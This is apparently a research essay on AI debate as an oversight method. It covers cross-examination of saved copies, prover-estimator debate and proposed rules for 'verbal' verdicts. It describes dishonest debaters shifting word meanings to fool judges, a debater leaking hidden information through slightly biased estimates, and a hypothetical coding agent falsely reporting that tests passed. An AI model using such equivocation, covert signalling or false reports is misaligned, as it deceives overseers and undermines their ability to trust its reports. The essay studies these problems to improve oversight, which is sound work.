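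The early debates were free exchanges of text. Even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not judge reliably. The dishonest debater could ignore questions or pretend not to understand them. In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question, to gain time and take control of the discussion. People often discover a verbal dispute by asking "What do you mean?", but here a debater asked it to avoid giving a definite answer.

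The team then gave debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters write an argument at the same time, using two to four claims and at most 250 characters in total. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other can concede or challenge each objection. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate narrows until no challenged objections remain or it reaches a depth limit, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

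This structure made it harder to change the subject but made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a short claim taken out of a longer argument loses much of the context that made its meaning clear.

### The displacement of the iceberg

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion *Y* by claiming that a sentence *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*. *X* has two reasonable readings, *X*<sub>1</sub>, which is true but does not imply *Y*, and *X*<sub>2</sub>, which implies *Y* but is false. If the opponent doubts that *X* is true, the debater claims to have meant *X*<sub>1</sub>. If the opponent doubts that *X* implies *Y*, the debater claims to have meant *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each reply is correct on its own, so an opponent who can attack only one step at a time never exposes the change in meaning.

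This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg would float lower once the air escaped, increasing its displacement and making the tub overflow. Here *X* is "The displacement of the iceberg increases" and *Y* is "The water spills over".

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, *X* is true, because more of the ice is under water after the air has escaped. But the tub need not overflow, since the air no longer takes up space below the waterline. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would raise the water. But displacement doesn't increase, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air that escapes weighs almost nothing.

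| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

The related phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" is even more ambiguous. It could refer to the volume of ice below the waterline, or to all the water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, which is more because it includes the space taken up by the air. "Weight" could mean mass multiplied by gravity or the net downward force, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. The displacement could also include air. Barnes and colleagues point out that any of these choices could decide whether a statement about the iceberg is correct.

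An honest debater could explain to the judge that the opponent needs the total displacement to increase but has defended only an increase for the ice. The team found that explaining the trick worked sometimes but not reliably, and they expected it to work less well with harder concepts than displacement. The honest debater could also ask which reading the opponent means before attacking either step. Asking is enough when there are only two readings. But some concepts take more words to define precisely than the judge has time to read, so at least two readings will remain even after all the clarifications that fit in the debate.

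A rule that any debater who makes an ambiguous argument loses would penalize honest debaters too, because nobody can define unfamiliar concepts precisely in 250 characters. A dishonest debater could then win easily by finding a loose phrase in the honest argument.

### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination addresses the problem by changing who answers the question. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote for AI debaters, it works as follows:

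1. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier, which may be a claim, an objection or an answer to a previous cross-examination.
2. The debater writes a question about it, using at most 200 characters.
3. The system creates a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The copy knows nothing about the later debate.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The debater can put the question to new copies a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
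6. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of who was questioned.

The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater decides to quote, so the rest of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

The third step makes this different from an ordinary request for clarification. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated factual claims for three rounds, and on each turn the judge could ask either of them to clarify something. A debater asked to clarify has read the whole exchange and can choose the definition that best protects its argument, whereas a saved copy has to answer before it knows which of its claims will be attacked.

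This is easy to arrange with language models, which have no memory of a debate apart from the text they are given. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can ask the same model again with the previous messages removed.

One commenter on the OpenAI writeup compared the dishonest debater to someone who cheats in a word-guessing game. The player claims to have a word in mind but, whenever the questioner gets close, switches to another that fits the answers given so far. Because the answers stay consistent, live questioning can't reveal the cheating. But if several copies of the player were each asked separately to name the word, they would probably name different ones.

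In the writeup's worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The debate narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. To defend it, the dishonest debater could say that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each half is true if "between" includes both ends, but adding them counts 5 twice, because the first range contains 2, 3 and 5 and the second contains 5 and 7.

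Before choosing what to attack, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent to restate "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and no more than 10. Under that definition, the two ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime, 7. The honest debater therefore attacks the opponent's count for the second range and quotes the copy's answer. If the copy had included 5 in the second range, the honest debater would have accepted both counts and objected that they don't add up to five different primes.

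In the iceberg example, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice. If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that this displacement increases but denies that the water must spill. If the copy usually includes the air, the honest debater attacks the other step by pointing out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower with the ice. The copy might also refuse to answer or reject both options. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question to meet any reasonable complaint and, if the copy still didn't answer, quote its replies as evidence of evasion.

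The evidence that cross-examination works in practice is informal. The team reported that it seemed promising in several examples, and at that stage team members were mostly testing the rules on themselves. In August 2020 Barnes advertised for outsiders who would try to break the protocol, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins.

### What ten copies can reveal

Simple arithmetic shows how often repeated questions would expose a debater whose meaning varies. The figures below are an illustration, not experimental results. Suppose that each copy gives one of two readings, independently of the others. It gives the first reading with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* copies answer, all of them give the first reading with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, and all of them give the second with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The questioner therefore sees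 both readings with probability

1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With ten copies, this is about 0.89 when *p* is 0.8, about 0.65 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when *p* is 1.

A debater can therefore avoid contradicting itself by giving the same answer every time. In the iceberg debate the argument would still fail, because each reading makes one of its steps fail and the honest debater would now know which one. The dishonest debater could still switch readings later, in the main debate, but the honest debater could then show the change by quoting a single answer from an early copy.

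The same arithmetic creates a risk for honest debaters. Suppose an honest model describes its meaning correctly 95% of the time and gives another reading 5% of the time. Ten copies will produce both readings about 40% of the time, and the rules let the opponent choose which answers to quote. Since the judges expect one debater to be honest throughout, they could take one careless answer as proof of lying. Developers could reduce this risk by showing the judges how all ten copies answered.

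### Evasion and unstable training

Barnes and colleagues thought that if some dishonest strategy could defeat cross-examination, it would probably combine evasion with inconsistency. They considered a copy of the debater that responds to "Do you agree that *C* is true?" by saying that the claim is badly framed and neither true nor false. They argued that the debater can then no longer rely on *C*, because the opponent would quote that answer. An argument needs some specific claims to succeed, and the debater should have to commit to those early.

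This is persuasive when the debater needs *C*, but less helpful when the question is badly framed. If Bob is asked whether the man goes round the squirrel, he would be right to say that it depends on what "goes round" means. A judge who has learned to treat non-committal answers as a sign of dishonesty would punish the most accurate answer. To avoid this, the judge could ask for an answer under each reading. An honest debater should be able to give both answers, while an evasive one would still have a reason to refuse.

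Cross-examination could also make training unstable. A dishonest debater's copies must give the same answers to avoid contradicting each other, but the opponent must not be able to predict those answers. The opponent may be a copy of the same model, with the same knowledge. The writeup compares this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical, teammates must make the same move or lose, and no team can coordinate in secret. If the players choose at random, teammates will match only a third of the time. If they follow a rule, the other team can work it out and beat it. The researchers thought that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would be content to keep, so a model trained on it might never settle into stable behaviour.

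Another commenter doubted that copies would know everything about each other, because two copies solving different puzzles would work separately and learn little about each other's solutions. Someone suggested in reply that the two debaters could share their internal computations as well as their trained parameters, which would in effect make them one model consulted twice.

### Versions for people

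Experimenters can't copy a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In the first, if a debater's answer about an earlier statement surprises the opponent, the debate goes back to the round in which the debater made that statement. The debater confirms the intended meaning, and the two replay the debate from there. Once they get through a debate without going back, each has been able to predict every answer that mattered, which has the same effect as committing to those answers at the start. This method relies on good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could keep sending the debate back.

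The other version, which the team had not tested, uses two teams of two. One member of each team debates while their partners wait outside. The debaters can write notes about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a definition to suit his argument, she can challenge him to say what an earlier statement meant. Bob's partner then comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to that statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told who gave which, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins outright. If Bob has changed his definition, his answer should look more convenient for his argument than his partner's does.

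Commenters on the writeup found problems with this. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with a less than even chance of convincing the judge should issue a challenge whether or not anyone has cheated. This would be true even if a wrong guess lost the team the debate, because a coin toss is still better than its chances with the judge. A challenge also lets a debater pass information to a partner who hasn't seen the debate so far. If each debate allowed only one challenge, the dishonest team could use it immediately to stop the honest team from using it later.

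One commenter proposed a simpler rule, under which Alice asks a yes-or-no question and wins if Bob and his partner answer differently. Bob and his partner could agree to always say "yes", although the organisers could counter this by randomly reversing the question for one of them. Alice could also ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it.

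The discussion also revealed that someone has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, a difficulty that would affect AI debaters too. This is the kind of question cross-examination was supposed to help with. If Bob answers "dog" and his partner answers "canine", a simple comparison of the words finds a difference. That difference wouldn't matter in most debates, but it could matter a great deal in a debate about wolves, because "canine" can also cover wolves.

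### Computations too large to describe

A mathematical argument also supports cross-examination. In this argument, a computer program runs for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and the dishonest debater states what is in the program's memory at the beginning, middle and end, but is wrong about the end. If the debaters can write out the memory in full, the honest debater can reliably win. At least one half of the run must contain a mistake, so the honest debater challenges that half, asks what was in memory at its midpoint, and repeats the process. Thirty halvings reduce a run of about a billion steps to a single step, which the judge can check.

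But the memory may be too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater can then only describe it, and each description will fit many exact states. This does little harm in the first round, because only one exact middle state follows from the beginning, only one leads to the false ending, and the two differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1). The honest debater asks for that bit and learns which half to attack. After another round or so, the debaters have only descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch. An enormous number of middle states may fit the beginning and an enormous number may fit the end, though none fits both. This is the iceberg problem with exponentially many readings instead of two, and no practical number of questions to the live debater can identify the faulty half.

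With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the opponent from the start of the debate about any bit of any state. These copies have no information about which part of the run is now in dispute. Barnes and colleagues work through the case in which, for every bit, the copies give one value more than half the time. The honest debater can then proceed as though the opponent had written down the whole history, and narrow the dispute to one false step. If the live opponent changes a bit to defend that step, asking several early copies the same question will very likely produce a contradiction.

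In complexity-theoretic terms, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be exponentially long, too long for a judge to read. But the judge can rely on answers about small parts of it, because copies of a debater that cannot communicate cannot reliably stay consistent unless they all describe the same proof. Complexity theorists had already found a similar gain when a verifier questions several untrusted parties separately instead of questioning just one.

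The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which ranks oversight methods by complexity class, notes that even ordinary debate falls to a smaller class without perfect play. Real debaters may be unable to find the mistake in a long argument, even when they know exactly what the opponent means. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

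Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing, provided that people could check the whole argument if they had enough time. In one example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn must exclude any study with a "clear methodological flaw". A debater estimates that a person would find such a flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If the opponent objects, human raters vote, and the debater wins if about three quarters of them agree that there is a flaw. But the raters may disagree about the study itself or about what counts as a "clear" flaw. The protocol treats both kinds of disagreement as randomness in human judgment, so the debater's estimate can be correct without anyone recognising that the raters' dispute is verbal. The copies don't help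 with this, because the protocol uses them to supply random numbers.

More recent theory sometimes uses the word "cross-examination" for a different method. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single error, and the judge checks only that place. No one questions a saved copy of a debater. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. The method saves the judge a great deal of work when the rule for each step is fixed, as it is for a logic gate, but English has no table of rules to show whether "its displacement increases" is correct.

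*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes all the main forms of debate, including cross-examination, as insufficient in some way. Prover-estimator debate, a later form, was designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, but it removed the exchange of counterarguments. The agenda lists as an open problem how to restore counterarguments and cross-examination without losing that advantage.

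### Two debaters who never waver

Cross-examination compares a debater's statements from different times, so it does not need two opposing debaters. *AI safety via market making* adapts it to a method in which one model predicts what a person will eventually conclude and another produces arguments to change that prediction. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the model that produced it, so a later argument can include questions to that copy that expose an earlier lie.

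For the same reason, cross-examination doesn't detect a dispute like the one about the squirrel, in which Alice and Bob each keep to one sense of "go round". In the formula above, *p* is 1 for both, so questioning ten copies reveals no more than questioning one. One commenter on the writeup thought that people often can't resolve a dispute because the question contains a vague definition, and gave the example "Are viruses alive?" Two biologists could each answer every question about viruses consistently even though they disagree only about what "alive" means.

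Requiring consistency also leaves a debater free to choose a convenient sense of a term at the outset. Holland and colleagues found a similar freedom in the protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Because the judge accepts estimates within a margin of error, a debater can shift every estimate slightly in one direction and still win. These shifts can convey information about a hidden matter, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose looking for persistent deviations across several rounds, since they would not be visible in any single round. Their study is not about word meanings, but a debater could similarly adopt a slightly unusual sense of "safe" or "harmful" in the first round and keep to it.

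Saved copies could still help compare what two consistent debaters mean. The system could put the same question to a copy of each debater from before either had seen the other's argument, so neither could adjust its answer to match the other's or differ from it. Barnes and her co-authors' rules allow a debater to question the opponent but don't require the questioner to answer the same question.

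Asking debaters to apply a term can reveal differences in meaning that asking for a definition might miss. If asked "What do you mean by 'billion'?", Fozzy and Guido might both reply "What English speakers mean", which would hide the difference between them. Asking both to write seven billion in digits would reveal it at once. For a word like "fish", which people can use without being able to define, it would be better to ask both debaters to classify a set of cases. Digits and yes-or-no answers about cases also make the "dog" and "canine" problem easier to handle, because comparing such answers requires less interpretation than comparing definitions.

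The same approach can help with questions that arise during a debate. In the discussion of their writeup, the OpenAI team said they wanted to define any question a debater writes by how a copy of that debater, saved at that moment, would explain it. They were less sure about the question that starts the debate, since its meaning depends on the person who asked it, who may not have thought about the difference between the two senses. In later experiments, a separate question-definer had the job of settling the wording.

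Debaters would have little reason to use even a good comparison. If the judge naturally understands "go round" in Alice's sense, Alice is already winning and gains nothing by pointing out that Bob means something else. Bob has more reason to raise it, but the rules still require the judge to choose one of them, and showing that each is right in their own sense doesn't give the judge a reason to choose Bob.

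## Could a debate end with the verdict that the dispute is verbal?

Under the usual rules, a debate could not end with that verdict. In most debate experiments, the researchers write two answers, assign one to each debater and have the judge choose between them. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were "not allowed to concede or abandon" their assigned statements. The AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) could give up particular sub-claims, but they too had to keep their initial answers. Under such instructions, Bob could admit that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not that this makes Alice right in her sense of "go round".

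The original game leaves more room for this verdict because debaters choose their own answers. Bob could answer "yes by the compass, but no if he has to get behind the squirrel", and a judge looking for the most useful true statement might well prefer that to a plain "yes". But Bob has to notice the ambiguity before he answers. If he says "no" and notices it two turns later, he loses the debate by changing his answer, just as Alice would have lost hers by switching from Alaska to Hawaii.

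### One bit per question

The mathematical theory of debate has a similar restriction. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) represents human judgment as an *oracle*, which a protocol can question but can't look inside. The oracle is a function *O*: {0,1}<sup>*n*</sup> → {0,1}, which takes a question written as *n* bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The question that starts the debate also has one correct answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise gives each question *x* one correct label *f*(*x*), and a debater who proposes an answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is that label. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits of a debate that a judge must read, the judge is again evaluating a fixed yes-or-no function.

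*O* is assumed to be a function, so it always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a debate puts the question "Does the man go round the squirrel?" to a judge twice, first after a remark about compass points and then after a remark about the squirrel's belly. A person might well say yes the first time and no the second, but *O* must give the same answer because the wording is the same. The assumption is harmless if every question spells out its own reading, as in "Does the man pass to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel?" But then someone must already have separated the readings, which is most of what recognising a verbal dispute involves.

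Li and colleagues' model has a third symbol, ⊥, which marks a rejected attempt to break a question into parts. A debater whose attempt is rejected loses immediately, so ⊥ can't serve as a verdict that the dispute is verbal.

### Arguments that depend on every step

Li and colleagues designed their protocol to deal with the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard parts, so that both debaters know there is a mistake but neither can find it. The standard example is a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but the dishonest debater says that it is, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that on ordinary computers.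 The problem also arose outside mathematics, in OpenAI's debates between people.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing the second debater's task. Alice, the *prover*, breaks a claim into *q* subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how probable each one is. Alice then chooses a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If Alice has hidden one false subclaim so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give each subclaim a 1/*q* probability of being false. The one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/*q* and Alice gains very little.

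But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving many of their subclaims low probabilities. An honest prover can therefore count on winning only with a *stable* argument, one in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion. The researchers had to redefine stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

Li and colleagues turn instability into an objection that Bob can raise. Each round has three steps:

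1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, must lead from her answers to the claim she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit *ρ*, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the next round is about that subclaim.

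After *d* rounds, the human judge answers the one question that remains.

In the main example, an AI agent doing a social science project claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. Suppose there are 12 papers and Alice says that eight support the assumption. If there is no majority, at least two of those eight don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a mistake by checking one of the eight at random. The sensitivity is the inverse of this, 4. It is also about 4 when Alice claims a two-thirds majority of a large number of papers. If she claims only 50 out of 99, a single mistake could overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. If the limit on sensitivity were 10, the two-thirds argument could go ahead, but Alice would lose for making the 50-out-of-99 argument.

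The general measure is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *block* is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each block *B* receives a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> of zero or more, and the weights of all the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

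max Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where Σ<sub>*B* ∋ *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

If 50 papers out of 99 support a conclusion, each supporting paper is a block on its own and can have a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If eight out of 12 support it, any two of the eight form a block. There are 28 such pairs and each paper is in seven of them, so each pair can have a weight of 1/7, for a total of 28/7 = 4. If a conclusion requires all of its *n* subclaims to be true, its sensitivity is *n*.

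If Alice's first answer is wrong, one run of the debate exposes the error with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With a limit of *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3 rounds, that is at least 1 in 64, so a few hundred runs would almost certainly expose it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything could take 99<sup>3</sup> questions, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to questioning the judge can do much better than debate.

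### Would the objection catch a change of meaning?

It would catch some. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers "support" the assumption if a paper with mixed results counts, and 49 if it doesn't. A tiny change in the meaning of "support" then reverses the conclusion. Bob doesn't have to notice the ambiguity, because a majority of 50 out of 99 is too fragile whatever might overturn it.

The measure would miss other cases, because it describes how much the conclusion depends on each answer, and a new meaning can change many answers at once. Suppose eight of the 12 papers "support" the assumption if a paper only has to use it, but only three do if the paper must have tested it. On Alice's reading, the sensitivity is still 4, so Bob has no objection to raise. He picks one of the eight papers, and the judge decides whether it supports the assumption in whichever sense comes to mind. If that is the stricter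 sense, Alice has a 5/8 chance of losing, even though she reported every paper correctly in her own sense.

An ambiguous word can also occur in the main claim. It then affects the rule for combining the subclaims, and Li and colleagues assume everyone accepts that rule at the outset. In the squirrel debate, Alice and Bob combine the same answers by different rules, because Alice considers only the compass points and Bob considers only front and back. Bob could therefore check any number of subclaims without finding a mistake.

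A dispute is wholly verbal if the debaters give the same answer to every subclaim and disagree only because they use different rules to get from those answers to a verdict on the main claim. A protocol could test for this by asking each debater to state a rule and applying both rules to the shared answers. But this again compares definitions, and it fails for words such as "fish" that people use without a definition.

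### Debaters who didn't choose their sides

Jenkins's sincerity requirement would exclude debaters who argue for an assigned side, so a judge has to compare the positions they defend instead of their beliefs. The judge can ask whether a person who believed everything Alice has argued and a person who believed everything Bob has argued would disagree about anything except a word.

But positions are much easier to change than beliefs. A camper who watched the squirrel can't just decide to believe that it turned its back on the man, but a debater who doesn't want the dispute to look verbal can simply say that it did. A test for verbal disputes between debaters therefore has to discourage such inventions, for example by requiring a debater to defend them for the rest of the debate.

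### Debates with more than two outcomes

No published experiment seems to have offered a debate judge the verdict "verbal", but a few systems come close. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, gave each of several AI agents a different document and had them discuss a question over several rounds. Another model then combined their answers. In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One agent has read about the basketball player, born in 1963, and another about a professor of the same name, born in 1956. A third has read a document with a false date, 1998. The system should give both correct dates, explain whose they are and leave out the false one.

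With the model Llama 3.3 70B, this system was 11.4 percentage points more accurate on ambiguous questions than an earlier method that groups documents and filters out unreliable ones. Wang and colleagues also built a harder set of 500 questions that mixes ambiguity with false and irrelevant documents. Existing methods answered at most 32.6% of these correctly, and the new system also has much room for improvement.

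The agents in this experiment had no reward for winning and could revise their answers, so they lost nothing by accepting that two answers were right. Ambiguous names are also easy to resolve, because a document usually makes clear which person it is about. Chalmers gives a harder example, in which two people may disagree about whether Michael Jordan is tall because one compares him with academics and the other with basketball players. They are talking about the same man, and no document would list the two senses of "tall".

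*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system with a third verdict, "unresolved". A model called the adjudicator scores each challenge and each reply, and gives this verdict if the scores are too close. The debaters also list their definitions separately, so that opponents can attack the definitions. Evidence or an assumption that relies on a definition can't be rated stronger than that definition.

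This makes differences in meaning easier to find, but a verdict of "unresolved" doesn't identify them, because scores may be close either when the debaters mean different things or when their arguments are equally good. The experiments weren't designed to separate these cases, but they did show how much the outcome depended on the adjudicator. In debates on whether free will exists, with ten debates per setting, an empiricist debater did better when the adjudicator scored arguments by logic, or by logic and duty-based ethics together. When the adjudicator scored them by ethics alone, a debater with supernatural beliefs did better, although the arguments were similar. Some disputes about free will may be verbal, but a verdict that reverses with the adjudicator's standards is poor evidence of which ones are.

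*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests holding a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. Debaters could argue in the same way about whether their dispute is verbal, if they had a procedure for settling that question.

### A rule based on elimination

The method of elimination could supply that procedure. The rule below is an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

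1. Either debater may claim that the dispute is verbal and name the word responsible.
2. The judge bars that word, other forms of it and any words that both debaters accept as synonyms.
3. The opponent has three attempts to state a disagreement without the barred words, and must explain how it bears on the original question.
4. The debater who made the claim accepts or denies each statement, or objects that it is irrelevant or matters only because of what some word means.
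5. If that debater denies a relevant statement, the claim fails. The rest of the debate is about the statement, and whoever wins on it wins the debate.
6. If all three attempts fail, the judge gives the verdict "verbal", names the word and records the answer for each meaning.

One relevant disagreement refutes the claim that a dispute is verbal, but only a failed search for one can support it. The rule therefore gives the search to the debater who gains most from finding one. If a capable opponent would be rewarded for finding a disagreement and still can't, that is better evidence that the dispute is verbal than the judge's own failure to think of one.

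The strength of the evidence depends on how often opponents find a real disagreement when there is one. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 disputes are verbal, and opponents find a real disagreement in 90% of the other 900. The rule will correctly label the 100 verbal disputes, but it will also label 90 substantive disputes as verbal, so nearly half of its "verbal" verdicts will be wrong. If opponents succeed 99% of the time, it will mislabel only nine substantive disputes, and about 92% of its "verbal" verdicts will be right.

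The fifth step discourages invented disagreements. If Alice claims that the squirrel dispute is verbal, Bob can keep the dispute going by saying that the squirrel turned its back on the man. Alice will deny this and her claim will fail, but Bob will then have to defend a falsehood for the rest of the debate, so Alice should win. Unfortunately, her win will also make "yes" look like the better answer about the squirrel, though nobody has shown that it is.

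The second step is fairly easy to enforce. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small language models play Taboo in Italian. In this party game, a player describes a word without using five related words so that others can guess it. When given the forbidden words, Gemma 3 4B avoided them in 91.2% of its descriptions, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 97.4% when it reasoned first. All of gpt-oss-20b's remaining mistakes involved words derived from the forbidden ones, so a ban on "deceive" should also cover "deceit" and "deceptive".

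The models were much worse at writing descriptions that conveyed the word. When Gemma guessed words from its own descriptions, its ten most likely guesses included the beginning of the right word only 11.3% of the time. When gpt-oss-20b guessed from the same descriptions, the figure was 3.6%. Blocking the forbidden words while Gemma was writing raised these figures to 17.0% and 8.8%. A judge has an easier task because the judge knows which word is forbidden, and larger models would probably do better. Still, a debater could obey the ban and leave the judge with little idea of what the disagreement is.

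Barring a word also helps only if the disagreement is about what that word means. In the test set used in *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), differences over definitions made up just 24.2% of the hidden disagreements.

### Did the agent deceive the user?

Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent to fix a bug and run the tests. The agent changes the code, doesn't run any tests and reports that they all passed. Alice argues that the agent deceived the user, and Bob argues that it did not.

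In one version of the case, the debaters agree about everything in the agent's log and about what the agent represented to itself. It didn't represent the tests as not having run. It wrote that they had passed because reports on this kind of task usually end that way. Alice says that an agent deceives someone whenever it causes a false belief with a report it had no basis for. Bob says that an agent deceives someone only if it represents its own report as false. He claims that the dispute is verbal and names the word "deceive". Alice makes her three attempts:

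| Alice's statement | Bob's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent reported results that it did not have." | He accepts it. | They agree. |
| "The report was dishonest." | He objects that they differ over "dishonest" in the same way as over "deceive". | The judge bars "dishonest". |
| "The developer should withdraw the agent." | He objects that they disagree about this only because company policy is to withdraw agents that "deceive" users. | The disagreement depends on the barred word. |

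The judge gives the verdict "verbal" and records that the agent deceived the user in Alice's sense but not in Bob's, and that it reported tests it had not run. The case is close to Chalmers's example of Sue, who said something false without believing it was false. The developer still learns what the agent did wrong. If Alice thought the agent should be withdrawn whatever the policy called its behaviour, and Bob thought it should stay in use, their disagreement would be substantive, though it might not be about the question they were given.

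In the other version, the log is the same and both debaters use "deceive" in Bob's sense, but they disagree about what the agent represented to itself. Alice thinks it represented the tests as not having run, while Bob thinks it had confused them with tests from an earlier task, which did pass. Bob again claims that the dispute is verbal. This time Alice needs only one attempt: "When the agent wrote its report, it represented these tests as not having run." If Bob accepts this, he has lost the argument about deception, so he denies it, and his claim that the dispute is verbal fails. The debaters then turn to evidence about the agent, such as the reasoning it wrote before its report.

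A judge who saw only the question, the log and the two answers couldn't tell these versions apart. The judge could see the difference only if the debaters had to say what they disagree about without using the word "deceive".

Bob might then claim that "represented" is ambiguous too. Perhaps Alice uses it for any trace in the model that would let a researcher work out that the tests hadn't run, while Bob uses it only for information that affects what the agent does. Alice could reply with a prediction: "If someone had asked the agent at that moment whether it had run the tests, it would have said no." Researchers could check this by restarting copies of the agent from that point and asking them. If Alice and Bob agreed about this prediction and every other one they could think of, their remaining dispute would probably be about the word "represented".

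The second version becomes partly verbal if Alice keeps her broader sense of "deceive". If she proves her statement about what the agent represented, both debaters will answer "yes". If Bob disproves it, he will answer "no" but Alice will still answer "yes". The judge could have them argue first about what the agent represented, and discuss the meaning of "deceive" only if Bob wins.

### What should a "verbal" verdict pay?

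When developers use debate for training, every verdict has to become a reward. An obvious choice is to treat "verbal" as a draw and give each debater half a win. But any debater who expected to lose would then want that verdict. Suppose a debater has a probability *p* of winning, and a claim that the dispute is verbal succeeds with probability *s*. If the debate simply continues after a failed claim, making the claim is worth

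*s*/2 + (1 − *s*)*p*.

This is more than *p* whenever *p* is below 1/2, however small *s* is. Training would therefore teach losing debaters to claim that every dispute was verbal. A debater defending an agent that had lied about its tests would have an especially strong reason to make this claim.

Fines for failed claims could help. If a debater has to pay an amount *c* to the opponent when a claim fails, the claim is worth making only if

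*c* < (1/2 − *p*) × *s*/(1 − *s*).

Suppose a debater has a 10% chance of winning, and claims that a dispute is verbal succeed 80% of the time when true and 20% of the time when false. The debater will make a true claim if the fine is below 1.6 wins, but a false one only if it is below 0.1. Any fine between these amounts would deter false claims but not true ones. This works only because the judge already accepts true claims more often than false ones. A fine can also discourage true claims in close debates. A debater with a 45% chance of winning would not make a true claim if the fine were more than 0.2 wins.

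Making a debater lose for wrongly claiming that the dispute is verbal does little to deter one who is already likely to lose. If a "verbal" verdict is worth half a win, a debater with a 2% chance of winning should make the claim whenever it has more than a 4% chance of success. But if the verdict earns neither debater anything, neither has a reason to ask for it. To avoid relying on the debaters, developers could have a neutral model apply the elimination rule to a random sample of debates, though this would mean running it on many disputes that are plainly substantive.

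*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* considers rewards that depend on how close each debater's answer is to the judge's final belief. A judge who saw that the squirrel dispute was verbal could report a belief of 50%, which would give both debaters the same reward, but a judge who understood nothing might also report 50%.

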